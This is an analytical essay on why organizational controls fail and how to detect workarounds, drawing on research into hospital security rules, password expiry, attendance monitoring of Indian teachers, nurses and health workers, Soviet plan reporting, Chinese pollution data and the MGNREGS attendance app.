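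The timeout helps prevent doctors from ordering drugs for the wrong patient. Koppel and colleagues cite earlier research in which doctors made this mistake because a computer was still open at someone else's record. Comparing minutes can't settle how much delay is worth accepting to prevent such errors, but it is a reason to look for a faster safeguard. If a badge reader cut each login to five seconds, 90 logins would take seven and a half minutes, or just under 1% of the day. Few clinicians in the survey by Thompson and colleagues objected to badges.

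When no cheaper version is available, an organization can tighten the control, provide an authorized way around it, or drop it.

### Tightening the control

Tightening a control can mean closer monitoring, heavier penalties or technical restrictions that are harder to avoid. It makes most sense when people are breaking the rule for their own benefit, like the employee who wanted colleagues to take the blame. *Everyday Cyber Security in Organisations* (Ertan, Crossland and colleagues, 2018), a literature review for Britain's Cabinet Office, found mixed results for both sanctions and rewards. The effects depended partly on the size of the sanction or reward and on conditions in the workplace. Some research found little effect, and rewards often failed when people gained more by breaking the rule. The review found the evidence on changing security behaviour too inconsistent to support firm recommendations.

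Warnings about danger have a similarly uneven record. In *BYOD Security*, Downer and Bhattacharya (2022) reviewed research on employees who use their own phones and laptops for work. One review they cite found that the perceived severity of a threat was among the strongest predictors of compliance, while another study found that it made no significant difference. They also cite employees who admitted to exploiting loopholes because they disagreed with a policy or had trouble using the security method. A penalty might change the minds of those who disagreed, but it wouldn't make the method easier to use.

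Controls are also hard to enforce. Kirlappos and colleagues point out that monitoring is expensive, penalties don't deter people if nobody applies them, and when most staff break a rule there are too many to discipline. In their sample, 43 of the 118 employees interviewed, more than a third, said they had resorted to unofficial practices because security measures blocked their work. An employer that punished all 43 would mostly be punishing people who had been trying to do their jobs.

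A technical block makes punishment unnecessary, but it can push people into worse workarounds. Slides by Smith (2016) list people who turned documents into images to get them out of a restricted system, sent work files to home email accounts, or used the telephone because it didn't require a password. The slides also mention government employees who worked from Starbucks.

Blocks can also create new dangers within the system. Koppel and colleagues describe hospital software that, for certain patients, would not let clinicians end their session until they had ordered a blood thinner. If the patient was already taking one, they had to order a second dose, quit, sign in again and cancel it. The second dose could have killed the patient if someone had given it before the cancellation. A compliance report would still have looked excellent, because every such patient had an order.

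When tightening a control fails, recorded violations drop but the work that depended on them continues. If blocked uploads fall to zero and outside partners still receive their documents on time, staff are probably sending them another way. Other signs of failure are more help desk calls and more identical entries in compulsory fields.

### Providing an exception route

Hospitals have good reasons to allow exceptions to limits on who can open patient records. Trainee doctors may change departments every 30 days, and a colleague may ask a trainee about a former patient whose record the trainee can no longer open. A rule that covered every such case in advance would have to be very complicated or very loose.

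Break-glass overrides handle such cases, but they work as a control only if they are rare enough for somebody to check the reasons staff give. Røstad and Edsberg (2006), in *A Study of Access Control Requirements for Healthcare Systems*, examined the access logs of a Norwegian hospital record system that relied heavily on exceptions. Staff used them so often and so widely that the researchers no longer considered them exceptions. The log was too large to audit for misuse, and many of the recorded reasons were standard phrases or contained little useful information. Although the hospital formally restricted access and held staff strictly accountable for overrides, they could open many records by giving a reason that nobody was likely to read.

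Review can quickly fall behind the number of overrides. Suppose staff make 2,000 overrides a day, and one in every 1,000, or two a day, is snooping. A full-time reviewer who spends three minutes on each override can check 140 in a seven-hour day, or 7% of the total. If the reviewer picks them at random and recognizes snooping every time, he or she will find about one of the 14 cases each week. Checking suspicious overrides first, such as those where the patient is a colleague or a celebrity, would catch more, but only if the records are detailed enough to identify them.

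Frequent exceptions are also good evidence of what is wrong with the ordinary rule. If most overrides on a ward come from trainees looking up last month's patients, the hospital could let them keep access for another month, and the remaining overrides would be easier to review. Røstad and Edsberg recommended using logs this way and making them more detailed to support it.

Qin, Freebairn and Smith (2013), in *Capability Exchange*, built a prototype that turns approved exceptions into standing rules. In one of their examples, a nurse had an order for a 10 mg tablet but only 5 mg tablets in stock. The older barcode system did not recognize two 5 mg tablets as the same dose, so the nurse had to withhold the drug or work outside the system. In the prototype, the nurse proposes two 5 mg tablets, and the doctor's approval replaces the original permission with a new one. The doctor can also approve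 similar swaps in advance so the next nurse doesn't have to wait.

The researchers demonstrated the software but did not test whether clinicians would find it easy to use. They accept that some changes need a second opinion. In one case they knew of, clinicians entered the volume of a one-litre drip bag as 0.85 litres so that the alarm would sound before the bag ran out. The record might then show 15% less medication than the patient had received. A rule that automatically allowed this change would have repeated the error for everyone.

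An exception route can also fail in the opposite way, if it is so slow or feels so risky that people avoid it. The log will then show very few overrides while staff keep borrowing passwords. A hospital should therefore track how many staff use the route, what share of all record openings go through it and how many of those openings someone reviews, and compare these figures with what observers see on the ward.

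### Dropping the rule

Some rules take more effort to follow than their protection is worth. For many years, organizations made people change their passwords on a schedule, often every month or every few months, so that a stolen password would stop working. As Herley notes, this helps only if the thief waits for weeks before using the password.

Adams and Sasse had already found that forcing people to change their passwords led them to choose simpler ones and write more of them down. Many people added a number to the same word, then had trouble remembering which number they had reached. In the hospital study by Koppel and colleagues, a medical informatics officer complained that password expiry made everyone write their passwords down. A doctor who visited a hospital once a month could spend as long at the help desk resetting an expired password as seeing patients.

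In *The Security of Modern Password Expiration* (2010), Zhang, Monrose and Reiter measured how much protection the change gave. They had successive passwords from more than 7,700 university accounts and wrote software that guessed a new password from an old one. For 17% of the accounts, five guesses at the login screen were enough on average. With a stolen file of encrypted passwords, where an attacker can make unlimited guesses, the software found 41% of the new passwords within seconds. The change kept an attacker out of many of the other accounts, at least for a while. The study included only people whose passwords expired, so it can't show whether they would have chosen stronger ones without the rule. But it showed that the benefit was much smaller than the policy assumed, and the drawbacks were already well known.

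The National Institute of Standards and Technology, which writes the password rules for US federal systems, advised against scheduled password changes in the 2017 edition of SP 800-63B and forbade them in the 2025 revision. Organizations that follow the revision must still force a change when there is evidence that someone has compromised a password.

Dropping a rule can fail if the rule also served a purpose that nobody had written down. Nineteen of the employees interviewed by Kirlappos and colleagues were worried about how the company managed access, and one said that five or six people who had left the business or moved elsewhere in it still had a password. Scheduled password expiry would eventually have locked them out, but without it the password works until someone remembers to change it. Signs of this failure would be logins to the accounts of people who have left, or shared passwords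 that stay the same after a team member leaves. Before ending expiry, an organization should make sure it closes accounts promptly and changes shared passwords whenever someone leaves.

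## Checking whether digital monitoring leads to penalties

An accurate record of who broke a rule may change very little if nobody acts on it. Three experiments in India examined this by studying attendance among teachers and health workers. Attendance suits such a test because researchers can check a monitoring device's records by visiting unannounced. In each experiment, they randomly chose which workplaces would get the devices, then visited both groups.

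### Cameras in village schools

Seva Mandir, a non-governmental organization in the Udaipur district of Rajasthan, runs about 150 small schools in remote villages. Each has one teacher, so the school closes when the teacher stays away. In August 2003 teachers were absent 44% of the time, although Seva Mandir scolded frequent absentees and threatened to dismiss them.

Duflo, Hanna and Ryan (2011) tested a stricter arrangement in *Incentives Work*. Seva Mandir gave cameras to the teachers of 57 schools, while 56 others carried on as before. A pupil photographed the teacher and the class at the start and end of each day. The camera stamped the date and time on every picture, and heavy tape and a seal covered the buttons for changing them. A day counted only if the two photographs were at least five hours apart and each showed at least eight children.

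Teachers without cameras earned a flat 1,000 rupees a month, then about $23. For a teacher with a camera and *d* valid days, monthly pay in rupees was

500 + 50 × max(0, *d* − 10)

Ten days or fewer therefore earned 500 rupees, 20 days earned 1,000 and a full month of 26 days earned 1,300.

Over the next 30 months, unannounced visits found teachers absent 21% of the time in the camera schools and 42% in the others. After a year, pupils in the camera schools scored 0.17 standard deviations higher on tests, enough to move an average pupil from the 50th to about the 57th percentile. When teachers were at school, visitors were as likely to find them teaching in the camera schools as in the others. Teachers who came because of the cameras therefore didn't seem to slack off, and their pupils got more days of lessons.

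The visits were also a check on the cameras, and the two agreed on 80% of the 1,337 days that had both a visit and a camera record. In 13% of cases, the visitor found the school open but the photographs didn't qualify, often because they were too close together. In only 4% of cases, the photographs counted as a full day but the visitor found the teacher missing in the middle of it. Although photographs can be faked, the errors here lowered teachers' pay more often than they raised it.

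No school had a camera without the pay rule, so it is hard to separate the effect of being watched from the effect of the money. Duflo and colleagues tried to do so using a quirk in the pay formula. A teacher who has worked five days, with five left in the month, can reach ten at most and will earn 500 rupees however many of the remaining days they work. The camera still records every absence, but attendance doesn't affect pay again until the count restarts on the first of the next month. Attendance among such teachers jumped at the start of the new month, but it did not jump among teachers who had already passed ten days.

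The researchers also used data from the camera schools to model teachers' choices. With the bonus set to zero, the model closely predicted attendance in the schools without cameras. This suggests that pay accounts for most or all of the effect, as long as no other pressure on teachers follows the same monthly cycle.

During another year of visits starting in September 2006, attendance was still 72% in the camera schools and 61% in the others. The gap had roughly halved but had lasted about four years. Seva Mandir collected the film, counted the days and paid the wages, and no supervisor could excuse an absence.

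### Time stamps for nurses

Seva Mandir then tried a similar scheme with government nurses in the same district. They worked at subcentres, the smallest public clinics, which an earlier survey had found closed 56% of the time. The scheme worked at first and then failed (Banerjee, Duflo and Glennerster, 2008, *Putting a Band-Aid on a Corpse*).

Each monitored nurse had to sign and stamp a register on the clinic wall three times a day. The machine that stamped the date and time had a locked case and a password. At 33 clinics with one nurse, Seva Mandir monitored the nurse on Mondays, when the district required every nurse to be at the clinic rather than at meetings or in the villages. At 16 clinics with two nurses, it monitored the second nurse three days a week. Another 39 single-nurse and 12 two-nurse clinics served as comparisons.

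In February 2006 the district's chief health officer announced that a nurse who missed more than half of the monitored days in a month would lose pay for each recorded absence. A nurse who did so in a second month would be suspended.

Seva Mandir kept the attendance records, but the health administration paid the nurses. Every month Seva Mandir reported the nurses' absences to the primary health centre, the next level up, where their supervisors had to deduct them from the nurses' pay. The supervisors also decided which absences to excuse. A day at an official meeting, or on a survey or vaccination round, was an "exempt day" and counted as attendance.

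Unannounced visits showed that monitoring greatly increased nurses' attendance at first, but the effect later disappeared. On Mondays at single-nurse clinics, monitored nurses were present 59% of the time from May to October 2006, compared with 30% for unmonitored nurses. From November to June, both groups were present 43% of the time. By July 2007, attendance had fallen to about 25% among monitored nurses, below the roughly 35% at clinics without the monitoring machines.

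The early gap is less certain than it looks from those percentages. Visits to the single-nurse comparison clinics began only in September 2006, so the 30% covers two months. The estimated Monday gap of 27.9 points has a standard error of 14.8, giving a 95% confidence interval from about −1 to 57. The gap across all days of the week, 24.3 points with an interval from about 6 to 43, is better evidence that the scheme worked at first.

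The official records help explain the collapse. In February 2006, the second nurses at two-nurse clinics were present for all or part of about 55% of monitored days and absent without excuse on almost 20%. About 17% were exempt days, and a machine problem prevented stamping on about 3%. Recorded attendance fell over the following months, but recorded absence did not rise. Instead, more days were recorded as exempt or as machine problems.

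Banerjee and colleagues chart this growth without stating a final percentage, but the visits allow a rough estimate. These nurses' presence on monitored days fell from over 60% in May 2006 to about 30% in July 2007. If recorded attendance fell by the same amount, about 30 more days in every 100 must have moved into those two categories.

A single exempt day could cancel a fine. Suppose a month has four Mondays and a nurse comes on one of them. Three absences out of four is more than half, so the nurse loses three days' pay. If the supervisor excuses one absence, the record shows two out of four, which is not more than half, and the nurse loses no pay.

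Nurses could cause machine problems themselves. A nurse whose machine broke didn't have to stamp until Seva Mandir replaced it, and Seva Mandir had to find the nurse at the clinic to do that. Some machines looked as if somebody had thrown them at a wall. In September 2007, a new rule required nurses to take a broken machine to a nearby office and collect it within three days.

Exempt days were harder to deal with because they needed the supervisors' cooperation. The health centres refused to give the researchers the official lists of exempt days. The increase in these days came from surveys and vaccination work in the villages, where nobody could check whether the nurse was working, and not from more frequent official meetings. It appeared even on Mondays, when nurses had no such duties. Either supervisors were handing out false assignments or they were accepting ones that nurses had made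 up. Seva Mandir gave the chief health officer graphs of the increase, yet fines became rare.

Banerjee and colleagues attribute this to a division within the authority. The head of the district proposed the penalties, and health officials could hardly refuse, but the nurses put pressure on them. Asking to cancel a rule that required nurses to come only half the time would have been embarrassing. Excusing the absences left the rule formally in place and gave the head of the district no grounds to discipline anyone.

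Patients put little pressure on officials to do better. Even while the scheme was working, open clinics averaged fewer than one patient at a time. Most people had already turned to private practitioners and traditional healers.

Exempt days allow exceptions to the attendance rules, and in Udaipur the people who reviewed them had a reason to approve them. Audits of similar schemes should therefore track both excused and unexcused absences. If attendance falls while unexcused absences stay flat, someone is probably excusing the extra absences.

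### Fingerprints in Karnataka

The southern state of Karnataka tried to limit supervisors' freedom to excuse absences. Its National Rural Health Mission, a government department, designed and raised the money for a fingerprint system for primary health centres, which have doctors as well as nurses. *The devil is in the details* (Dhaliwal and Hanna, 2017) studied 322 centres, 140 of which received the system. Staff scanned a thumb when they arrived and left, and a mobile phone sent the data to the state capital each day.

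The state planned to deduct unauthorized absences from employees' leave. This would have cost them money, because they could exchange some unused leave for cash. Doctors could have up to five exempt days a month, nurses two and other staff three. Sub-district health officers could approve more. The state told them to do so rarely and warned that their superiors would review the pattern of approvals, but the officers approved almost every request.

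Unannounced visits between August 2011 and November 2012 produced these results:

| Staff | Present at centres without the system | Change at centres with it |
|---|---|---|
| All staff | 39.6% | +3.4 points (8.7%) |
| All medical staff | 37.3% | +5.5 points (14.7%) |
| Doctors | 30.9% | +1.4 points (no clear effect) |
| Nurses, laboratory technicians and pharmacists | 40.1% | +7.3 points (18%) |

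Attendance among medical staff rose by 14.7%, but they were still absent more than half the time. J-PAL's *Limits of technological solutions to provider monitoring*, a case study from the research centre that Dhaliwal directs, states that overall attendance did not increase. The published paper shows a small increase overall, but none for doctors, whose attendance was the state's priority.

Most of the gain came between 9 and 10 a.m. Nurses said they were taking earlier buses. Doctors were also about 13 percentage points more likely to be present in that hour, but not over the whole day. A patient's chance of finding at least one doctor or nurse barely changed.

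The leave deductions never happened. Before deducting leave, the state had to send the employee a notice and wait for an explanation. The sub-district officer could then deduct casual leave, which expires every year. Deducting the more valuable leave required a second notice, another reply, approval from a director outside the Mission and action by the Accountant General's office. In the three months before the final survey, only 7% of doctors at centres with the system had issued any such notice to their staff, compared with 9% elsewhere. The state also announced awards for good attendance, but the awards it gave in 2012 were unrelated to the fingerprint data.

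Attendance rose anyway, so records may matter even when no one acts on them. Dhaliwal and Hanna suggest that lower-ranking staff didn't want their superiors to see them as delinquent. Sub-district officers expected nurses to be at work 23 or 24 days a month but doctors only 16, so doctors had less reason to be ashamed of an absence. Staff may also have believed at first that the state would deduct their leave. The effect seemed to shrink in the last round of visits, when the Mission's leadership had changed and the pilot was winding down, but that could be chance.

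### Healthier babies and fewer births at the centres

Mothers near the centres with fingerprint readers reported birth weights 67 grams higher on average than mothers elsewhere. The share of babies born under 2,500 grams was 4.6 percentage points lower than the 17.7% elsewhere. Both results are significant only at the 10% level, and the weights are self-reported, though interviewers asked to see a health card where one was available.

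One possible reason is better care in pregnancy. Women near these centres were 10.6 percentage points more likely to receive the recommended iron and folic acid, which only 39% of women elsewhere received. But the gain in birth weight was larger than earlier studies of such supplements had found. Longer or better appointments might explain the rest, though Dhaliwal and Hanna did not measure their length.

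Births moved away from the monitored centres. The share at a primary health centre was 7.9 percentage points lower than the 28.8% elsewhere, and the share at large public or private hospitals, which the fingerprint scheme did not cover, was 10.2 points higher.

This could be good news if nurses were spending more time with pregnant women and sending risky cases to better-equipped hospitals. Women who gave birth late were somewhat more likely to go to a large hospital, but the difference was not statistically clear, and older women did not show this pattern. The scheme may also have drawn attention to missing doctors, since women near the monitored centres were less satisfied with staff availability. Doctors may also have been steering patients to their own private practices, which would be less welcome.

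Some evidence suggests that staff were making up for the extra burden at patients' expense. Women near the monitored centres paid more for delivery, including those who gave birth at the centres. They also knew of about 7% fewer state benefits for new mothers, and may have received fewer. Dhaliwal and Hanna could not determine which explanation mattered most. If doctors were diverting patients, monitoring attendance had shifted misconduct to another kind that the monitoring did not detect.

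### What kept the penalties from working

Faulty records were part of the problem in Karnataka. The fingerprint reader and phone were both working on only 66% of visits. In 43% of cases where a visitor found an employee at work, the employee had not scanned a thumb all day. In 7% of cases where a visitor found an employee missing, the machine showed at least five and a half hours of attendance. An official who deducted leave based on these records alone would have punished many people who had come to work. But staff also had little reason to scan every day when missing a scan carried no penalty.

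Technology is a weaker explanation for the failure in Udaipur. The same NGO ran both schemes there with similar safeguards against tampering, and the teachers' scheme had a comparable loophole, since a teacher whose camera broke got credit for the missing day. Job security doesn't fully explain the difference either. The second nurses had yearly contracts, as such teachers usually do. The scheme seemed to work longer for them, but its effect had also vanished by mid-2007. The most obvious remaining difference is that Seva Mandir paid the teachers itself, while the nurses' pay depended on officials who preferred not to cut it. But nobody assigned that difference at random, and the two jobs differed in other ways.

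Middle-ranking officials had little reason to enforce the rules in Karnataka either, because enforcement would have brought complaints from staff and done nothing for the officials' careers. When Dhaliwal and Hanna asked sub-district officers to rank their health centres, the rankings had no relation to staff attendance. The Mission's director held three video conferences to scold the officers, who apologized and promised to follow up, but attendance did not improve in the following days.

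But senior officials were reluctant to penalize staff too. At the first training sessions, a programme officer from state headquarters told staff that she did not want to deduct their leave or pay. While designing the scheme, the state raised the doctors' allowance of exempt days from three a month to five. After seeing the results, senior officials dropped their plan to expand the system and said that nobody at any level was able or willing to enforce the penalties.

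Economists often describe such schemes with a principal-agent model, in which the principal (here the state) wants a job done and the agent (the employee) would rather do less. Better monitoring helps the principal reward or punish the agent. The model usually treats the principal as a single decision-maker with one goal. Dhaliwal and Hanna instead found an "amorphous principal", a group of officials who wanted both better attendance and contented staff but disagreed about how to balance the two.

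Local politicians were not demanding enforcement either. *Deal with the Devil* (Dhaliwal and Hanna 2014), an earlier version of the study, reports that 77% of village councils were satisfied or very satisfied with doctors' attendance, despite the high rate of absence. Some worried that they would upset doctors by asking them to come more often. The published version omits these results, so they deserve less weight.

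Leniency towards doctors may have been sensible. In the 2014 version, Dhaliwal and Hanna call it an "implicit deal" in which the state tolerates absence and private practice to keep staff in rural posts. One in five centres had an unfilled doctor's post. Most of the medical students they interviewed preferred the private sector, and some of those who preferred government work liked the lack of monitoring. Even without penalties, centres with fingerprint readers attracted fewer new nurses, technicians and pharmacists.

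The state never enforced the rules, so the experiment can't show how many doctors would have left if it had. Overlooking absences to keep staff also makes less sense for nurses. Nearly all the nursing students in Karnataka preferred government jobs, which paid better than private ones, yet the state didn't deduct nurses' leave either. In Udaipur, almost every subcentre had a nurse, and the rule required attendance on only half of the monitored days.

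A less demanding rule might achieve more if the state were willing to enforce it. Doctors in Karnataka officially had to work seven days a week, which many local supervisors considered unreasonable. Their 31% attendance rate amounted to about nine days in a 30-day month. If the state required only the 16 days that sub-district officers already expected, and doctors complied, patients would see them far more often. Dhaliwal and Hanna raise the possibility of this kind of trade, with easier requirements in return for enforcement, but did not test it.

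### When monitoring works without a fine

J-PAL's *Incentives for Nurses in the Public Health Care System in Udaipur, India* warns, based on the failure there, that incentives quickly break down if supervisors have any discretion over them. Later studies suggest this warning is too strong, because some monitoring has worked without automatic penalties.

In 2018 the Indian state of Telangana began giving landowning farmers 4,000 rupees an acre before each growing season. Local agricultural officers had to deliver cheques to 5.7 million farmers. Muralidharan, Niehaus and colleagues (2021), in *Improving Last-Mile Service Delivery Using Phone-Based Monitoring*, randomly chose about a quarter of the 498 officers to be told about phone monitoring. The state's commissioner of agriculture personally told them by video that a call centre would phone at least 100 of each officer's farmers and report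 the results to the officer's superiors.

Bank records, which the officers did not control, provided an independent check. Without the calls, 83% of farmers eventually cashed their cheques. The announcement raised this by 1.3 percentage points, cutting the number of unpaid farmers by 7.8%. It also raised the share paid before the monsoon by 2.4 percentage points, from 69%. The gains were small, but the monitoring cost only 3.6 cents for each additional dollar that reached farmers.

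The reports arrived after officers had delivered nearly 95% of the cheques they would deliver, so superiors could hardly have used them to improve the results. Muralidharan and colleagues conclude that officers worked harder because they expected their superiors to see how they had done. The calls also went straight to farmers, so officers could not edit the record. The researchers caution that such monitoring should help only where political leaders want better service, as Telangana's did.

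Their study covers a single round of payments. The nurses in Udaipur also responded to monitoring at first, but attended less as their supervisors excused more absences. Agricultural officers might do the same if several rounds of reports had no consequences.

Evidence from Pakistan shows the effect of a superior's attention more directly. Callen, Gulzar and colleagues (2020), in *Data and Policy Decisions*, studied a smartphone app that sent inspectors' reports on rural clinics to senior officials. Inspections roughly doubled after six months, but staff attendance did not clearly rise. In the districts with the app, highlighting poorly performing clinics on the officials' screens raised doctors' attendance by 75%. A 2018 draft of the paper puts the increase at 18.1 percentage points from a base of 24.5%.

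So doctors' attendance can improve, at least from a very low level, when a senior official notices which clinics are doing badly. Whether officials respond may depend on politics. *The Political Economy of Public Sector Absence* (Callen, Gulzar and colleagues, 2016) found that both the app and the highlighted reports had more effect in politically competitive constituencies, where politicians may have more to lose from an empty clinic.

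## Comparing the data the centre receives with what happened

In the Indian attendance experiments, researchers could measure the errors in official records because they sent visitors to see who was at work. Central authorities seldom do this and usually depend on reports from people whose pay or career may suffer if the figures look bad. Testing such reports requires a second source that those people don't control.

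### Soviet factories

The Soviet Union ran its industry on such reports for some sixty years. Planners set each factory an output target and allotted it materials, and a manager's bonus and career depended heavily on meeting the target. In "The Informal Organization of the Soviet Firm" (1952) and *Factory and Manager in the USSR* (1957), the economist Joseph Berliner described how managers coped. He drew on interviews with Soviet émigrés, who no longer had to please a superior.

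Managers kept hidden reserves of labour, materials and plant capacity, partly because planners tended to raise a factory's target after the factory beat it. Managers also padded their reports, for instance by counting unfinished goods as finished. When supplies failed to arrive, they sent out *tolkachi* ("pushers"), who used personal connections to get them.

The planners' figures therefore understated capacity and overstated output. No single correction applied to every report could fix this. Suppose one factory makes 104% of its target and reports 100% to avoid a higher target next year, while another makes 96% and reports 100% to earn the bonus. The average of the two reports is right, but the planner can't tell from them which factory exceeded its target and which fell short.

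In *Forging Success*, Harrison (2010) studied accounting fraud by Soviet managers between 1943 and 1962. False figures for the value of production were apparently widespread in some branches of the economy and at some periods, and the cases commonly involved a conspiracy. Conspiracies are a problem for auditors because the conspirators can make their documents agree. The cases also can't show what share of all reports were false, since they include only discovered frauds.

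Scholars disagree about whether this informal dealing weakened the plan or kept it working. Ledeneva (2007), in *Blat, Kompromat and Siloviki*, argues that the Soviet system was never really a planned economy, and that people had to offset its over-centralization through informal exchange and lobbying. *Blat* is Russian for getting things through personal favours. Harrison puts more weight on the waste that resulted from managers competing for political credit rather than customers.

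Each view fits some of the practices better than others. If one factory has spare steel and another has spare bearings, a fixer who arranges a swap lets both produce more. A padded report has the opposite effect. If a plant reports 1,000 engines but has made 900, planners will promise other factories 100 engines that don't exist, and those factories will then need fixers. Hoarding also helped cause the shortages that the fixers relieved. Nobody can settle the net effect, because that would require observing a Soviet economy with the same plan and no informal dealing. In both accounts, though, the plan governed less of what factories did than its figures suggested.

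### How to make the comparison

The most direct test is to visit a random sample of places without warning and compare what is there with the record for the same time. The visitor should have no stake in the result and should not know beforehand what the record shows.

Take an invented programme with 1,000 workers on its list for a given day. The official record marks 700 of them present. Visitors find 560 of those 700, and also find 60 workers whom the record leaves out:

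| | Visitor finds the worker | Visitor does not | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded as present | 560 | 140 | 700 |
| Not recorded | 60 | 240 | 300 |
| Total | 620 | 380 | 1,000 |

The record overstates attendance by 13% (700 entries against 620 people). But 20% of the entries are false (140 of 700), and the record misses almost 10% of the people who came (60 of 620). If it had missed 140 people instead of 60, the totals would have matched even though 20% of the entries were false. Comparing totals is therefore a weak test, and an investigator should match individual entries wherever possible.

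Researchers can't check past events by visiting a site, and pollution readings leave nothing there to inspect. In such cases they have to look for traces of manipulation in the data.

### Air pollution readings in China

Between about 2008 and 2012, Chinese cities reported their own number of "Blue Sky Days", on which a pollution index stayed within a set limit. A discussant's slides on *Strategic Capture of Monitors* (2026), a paper about pollution control in China, describe how Ghanem and Zhang (2014) detected manipulation in these reports. If a city reports accurately, it should have roughly as many days just over the limit as just under it. Ghanem and Zhang found that the reported values bunched at the limit, as they would if officials had lowered the values on bad days to meet it.

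This test doesn't require a second instrument, but it detects only changes made near the cutoff. If a city lowered every reading by 20%, the readings would not cluster near the cutoff.

From 2013, China built a national network of about 1,500 automated air pollution monitoring stations across 367 cities, which reported in real time. In *Can Technology Solve the Principal-Agent Problem?*, Greenstone, He and colleagues (2022) used the switch to automated monitoring to estimate how inaccurate earlier reports of PM10 (airborne particles up to 10 micrometres across) had been.

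Their method, called regression discontinuity, compares reported pollution just before and just after the day a city automated its monitoring. Real pollution varies with the weather and the season, but there is no reason to expect a jump on that day. If the reported figure jumps, the most likely explanation is that the reporting changed. Cities automated on different days, so a single national event, such as a cold spell or a clean-air campaign, is unlikely to explain jumps in all of them.

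Across 654 such comparisons, reported PM10 rose by 35% immediately and stayed higher. Air that gave a reading of 135 after automation would have appeared as about 100 before it:

1 − (1 ÷ 1.35) ≈ 0.26

So the old reports left out about a quarter of the pollution that the automated monitors recorded. In the working-paper version, Greenstone and colleagues add that the under-reporting was larger in poorer cities and cities with dirtier air.

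People in these cities seem to have at least partly believed the old figures. Online searches for face masks and air filters, which predict purchases well, rose after automation. The false reports had probably led some people to buy less protection than they would have wanted.

The 35% difference between the two ways of reporting is strong evidence that the earlier reports were wrong, but some of it could come from honest errors or older equipment. The difference was larger in dirtier cities, which suggests deliberate under-reporting because officials there had more to hide, though those cities might also have had worse equipment.

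Once readings went straight to the centre, officials who wanted better numbers had to change the air that reached the instrument. In Xi'an in 2016, local environmental officials blocked the air intakes of monitoring equipment with cotton yarn, and a court later convicted several of them. Others cleaned the air around a station, which is harder to call fraud. In January 2018, a mist cannon spraying outside an environmental bureau in the northern city of Shizuishan coated the building in ice. The monitor there could accurately measure the air at its inlet and still be a poor guide to the air a few streets away.

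The companies that run the stations are another weak point. In *Strategic Capture of Monitors*, Fisman and colleagues (2026) studied a reform that assigned outside monitors to local areas. Procurement deals with the assigned monitor followed. After these deals, the stations reported less pollution and enforcement actions against nearby polluting firms fell. The researchers interpret this as capture, meaning that the monitor came to serve the people it was supposed to watch. Cleaner air could also explain both declines, so telling capture from real improvement requires a measure that neither the company nor the city controls, such as satellite readings of haze.

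### Attendance photographs in India

Until July 2026, the Mahatma Gandhi National Rural Employment Guarantee Scheme (MGNREGS) entitled rural households in India to 100 days of paid manual work a year. Its attendance app, the National Mobile Monitoring System (NMMS), was supposed to stop officials from claiming wages for people who had not worked. A worksite supervisor photographs the workers at the start and end of the day, and the app adds the time and location. The rural development ministry introduced the app in 2021 and made it mandatory in 2022.

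On 8 July 2025 the ministry told the states in a letter that supervisors and officials were misusing the digital attendance system. Down To Earth's *Rural ministry backtracks on digital-first attendance system for MGNREGS workers* lists the seven problems in the letter. The right-hand column below gives possible ways for a checker to detect each one.

| Problem the ministry found | What could reveal it |
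|---|---|
| Photographs unrelated to the work | A person looking at the picture |
| Old photographs in place of live ones | A test for a live face, or a search for reused images |
| Recorded number of workers differs from the number on site | A head count |
| Recorded gender does not match the photograph | Comparison with the register |
| The same photograph on several attendance rolls | A search for duplicates |
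| Morning and afternoon photographs do not match | Comparison of the two |
| No afternoon photograph | An automatic flag |

The app had a safeguard against the last problem. If a supervisor skipped the afternoon photograph, the app blocked them from taking attendance the next day. Many users got around this by uninstalling and reinstalling it.

A checker can find most of these problems by looking at the photographs, which may be why the ministry found them. Nobody can tell from a photograph whether the people in it worked between the morning and the afternoon. The list also doesn't show how often the problems occur. Local inquiries can be more specific. *Two contractual staff removed on charges of attendance fraud in MGNREGA Scheme* (The Week, 2025) reports that an inquiry in the district of Raichur found anomalies in at least 176 attendance rolls covering 1,489 workers. Some photographs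 showed different people from the workers on the roll, and the same person appeared on several rolls. But the article doesn't give the number of rolls examined, so even for Raichur we can't tell how common this was.

A fake photograph doesn't always mean that the worker was absent, so the number of fake photographs doesn't measure the amount of wages stolen. Under the July 2025 rules, a worker with only one photograph got half a day's pay, and a worker with none got nothing. Chakradhar Buddha of LibTech India, a research and advocacy group, objects in The Wire's *Two Photos or No Pay* that the scheme was meant to pay for the amount of work done. A supervisor whose afternoon photograph failed to upload might well photograph the morning's picture so that people who had worked all day would get their wages.

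As a remedy, the ministry required village councils to examine all the photographs every day, and officials at the block, district and state levels to cross-check 20%, 10% and 5% of them. Buddha argues that this was a huge task and that the ministry provided no extra staff to do it.

The average workload may be less of a problem than he suggests. IANS's *10.88 crore active workers registered under 'VB-G RAM G' scheme* (2026) reports about 2.02 million active worksites and 231,000 village councils running works under the successor scheme. At two photographs per site, that is about 4 million a day, or 17 per council. Large sites would need more, and Buddha points out that some areas produce thousands a day in summer. The more serious weakness is that the councils were checking works they ran themselves. Officials at higher levels were more independent of the works, but they too were checking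 photographs rather than worksites.

Three weeks after the letter, a member of parliament asked how many discrepancies there had been between the app and the paper attendance rolls. The Ministry of Rural Development's *Discrepancies in NMMS App* (2025) states that no cases had been reported. This could be true even if workers were invented, because the two records, like the documents of Harrison's conspirators, are not independent. If the same supervisor fills in the paper roll and takes the photographs, an invented worker will appear in both, and the records will agree.

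The ministry also stated that 95.59% of attendance had been recorded through the app so far that financial year. This figure measures how widely the app was used, not whether the entries were true. The ministry had received 95 complaints about the app through the central grievance system, almost half of them from Bihar. Complaints are also a poor measure of errors, because many workers have no smartphone and can't easily check what the app recorded about them, and workers paid for a day they spent at home have no reason to complain.

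### Face matching and live images

The ministry then added an identity check. According to LibTech (2025), each worker registers once with a face photograph linked to Aadhaar, India's national biometric identity system, and the app records attendance only if the daily photograph matches that image. The Wire's *The Aadhaar e-KYC Has Led to the Silent Shrinking* reports that from November 2025 the app accepted only workers who had registered.

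Face matching should prevent a supervisor from putting a stranger in a worker's place, but a printed photograph of the right worker can still match, and this has apparently happened. Andhrajyothy's *ఉపాధి హామీలో ఏఐ వెరిఫికేషన్‌* (2026), which dates the start of face authentication to March 2026, reports that fake attendance continued and that people were photographing photographs. The Wire's *NMMS Didn't End Corruption in MGNREGA* describes the opposite error, in which the app failed for three days in a row to recognize a worker of more than ten years' standing.

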